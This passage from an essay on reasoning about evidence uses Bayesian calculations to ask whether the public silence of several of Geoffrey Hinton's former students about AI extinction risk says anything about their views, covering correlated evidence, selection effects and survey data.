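It is tempting to think that one silence proves little but five must prove something. Suppose someone starts with a 40% chance that Hinton's former students share his worry as a group, and treats each of the five as a separate person who gave no view when asked. They would multiply the probabilities:

- If the group is worried, five silences have a probability of 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.031.
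- If the group is not worried, five silences have a probability of 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.590.

Bayes' rule then gives (0.40 × 0.031) ÷ (0.40 × 0.031 + 0.60 × 0.590), or about 3%. It looks as if the group has almost certainly rejected Hinton's view.

The calculation uses 0.5 and 0.9, but those figures apply to people who avoided a direct question, and there is no evidence that these five did. With the figures for a missing signature, the same multiplication lowers 40% only to 35%. Two of the five also have not been silent, since Salakhutdinov has a public stance and Ba has made a forecast about self-improving AI.

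The multiplication also wrongly assumes that the silences are independent, meaning that each would be new evidence even if we already knew about the others. Mnih, Graves and Ghahramani have all worked for DeepMind, and all five researchers belong to a field where people distrust speculation. If one of these shared causes explains the first silence, it probably explains the next one too.

A shared cause can have a large effect. Suppose there is a 30% chance that some common habit keeps all five quiet whatever they believe, and otherwise each decides independently. Each person's overall chance of silence is still 0.5 if worried and 0.9 if not. The probability that all five are silent is then about 0.30 if the group is worried and 0.62 if it is not. The 0.30 comes almost entirely from the shared habit, because five worried people deciding independently would hardly ever all stay quiet. Given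 five silences, the probability that the group is worried is 24%, compared with 3% if there were no shared habit. One silence alone lowers it to 27%, so the other four add almost nothing.

The hypothesis is also strange because a group of former students does not have a single view. Sutskever signed the extinction statement and LeCun thinks such fears are misplaced, though both worked under Hinton. If three non-signers are picked at random and each independently has a 39% chance of being worried, there is a 23% chance that none is worried, a 6% chance that all three are, and a 71% chance that they disagree.

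### The five were picked for being quiet

Sober discusses the example of a fishing net with holes that let all the small fish escape. We can't tell from a catch of large fish whether every fish in the lake is large or only half of them are, because the net would have come up full of large fish either way.

Choosing researchers because they are quiet has the same effect. Someone looking for five quiet people among those Hinton trained could find them whether a fifth of the group was quiet or nine tenths. Because of this *selection effect*, the likelihood ratio is about 1, and the quietness of Mnih, Graves and the others is no evidence of how common quietness is in the whole group.

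Each person's silence is still weak evidence of what they believe. Whoever picked the five looked at their public statements, not their private beliefs, so a missing signature still has the likelihood ratio of 0.955 for each of them. But because the five were selected this way, their silence does not show that Hinton's students in general are quiet, so it can't be used to argue that his students think he is wrong.

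A better method would be to list everyone Hinton trained and search for each of them equally thoroughly. The roster of sixteen is only a partial attempt at this, since it leaves out most of his doctoral students and the searches were uneven.

Campaigners can make the same mistake in the other direction. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book about the danger of AI, quotes eleven people on how likely a catastrophe is, and all eleven signed the extinction statement. The page includes Sutskever but not LeCun. It also quotes the 48% from 2022, although the figure for the same question was 38% a year later.

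"Agreeing with Hinton" is ambiguous because his own estimates vary. He usually puts the existential threat at 10% to 20%, but in 2024 he said he actually thought it was above 50%. A former student who put the risk at 10% would agree with most of his interviews but disagree sharply with that statement.

### Does silence mean agreement?

Someone might assume that quiet researchers privately agree with Hinton's warnings but don't dare to say so, rather than that they reject them. The proverb "silence gives consent" supports this assumption, and philosophers have examined the idea behind it.

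Two philosophy papers give reasons not to treat silence as agreement by default. Silence may seem to show acceptance if people have a duty to object to claims they think are false. Lackey (2018), in *Silence and Objecting*, argues that the standard account of this duty is too idealised, because it ignores people whose social position makes objecting difficult. Tanesini (2017), in *Eloquent Silences*, argues that silence used to communicate does not usually express acceptance and can be a form of protest. These arguments apply less directly here, because well-paid AI researchers are not the people Lackey has most in mind, and there is no sign that Mnih or Graves is using silence to communicate anything.

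Silence is also weak evidence of hidden agreement. In the earlier example, 20 of the 400 worried researchers spoke up by signing. If we ignore the three unworried signers and suppose that 60 of the 600 unworried researchers dismiss the risk in public, as LeCun does, 380 worried and 540 unworried researchers remain silent. Silence then raises the probability that a researcher is worried, but only from 40% to 41%.

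This result is compatible with the earlier one, in which a missing signature lowered the probability. A missing signature shows only that a researcher did not express concern in that way. Complete silence also means that they did not dismiss the risk. Sober appeals to the *principle of total evidence*, under which we should use the most detailed description of our observations. A more detailed description can support the opposite conclusion.

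Fear of speaking could not change the result much. Even if every worried researcher kept quiet, 400 of the 940 silent ones, or 43%, would be worried. With all of them silent, a silent researcher would be more likely than not to be worried only if over a third of the unworried researchers dismissed the risk in public, and nothing in the record suggests that so many do.

There is also direct evidence that many researchers are sceptical. In 2023 Grace and colleagues asked researchers how far people's concerns about future risks from AI come from misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% of them answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Some of those respondents may still have given extinction a 10% chance. But it would be a mistake to assume that a quiet member of this field agrees with Hinton.

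### What a single statement can do

Someone who checked only the petitions would have treated Salakhutdinov as another non-signer and started from 39%. His two interviews make that number irrelevant. They show a mixture of concern and optimism that a calculation from silence could not have produced, because its only categories were worried and not worried, and he doesn't fit neatly into either.

Even now it is unclear which category he belongs in, because his "non-zero" chance of very dangerous models could be above or below 10%. He also placed himself "in the optimistic camp", but nearly half of the optimists in the 2023 survey gave at least a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome. It is better to report what he said than to turn it into a probability.

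His case also suggests giving less weight to other people's silence, because a search of the major newspapers would have missed both interviews. If a search finds only 60% of the statements that researchers make, some of the people who seem to have avoided the subject will have answered clearly somewhere else. With the earlier figures of 0.5 and 0.9 for a direct question, finding nothing would then lower the probability of worry from 40% to 33%, instead of 27%. For Mnih and Graves, the change should be even smaller, because the sources found don't show that anyone asked them the question.
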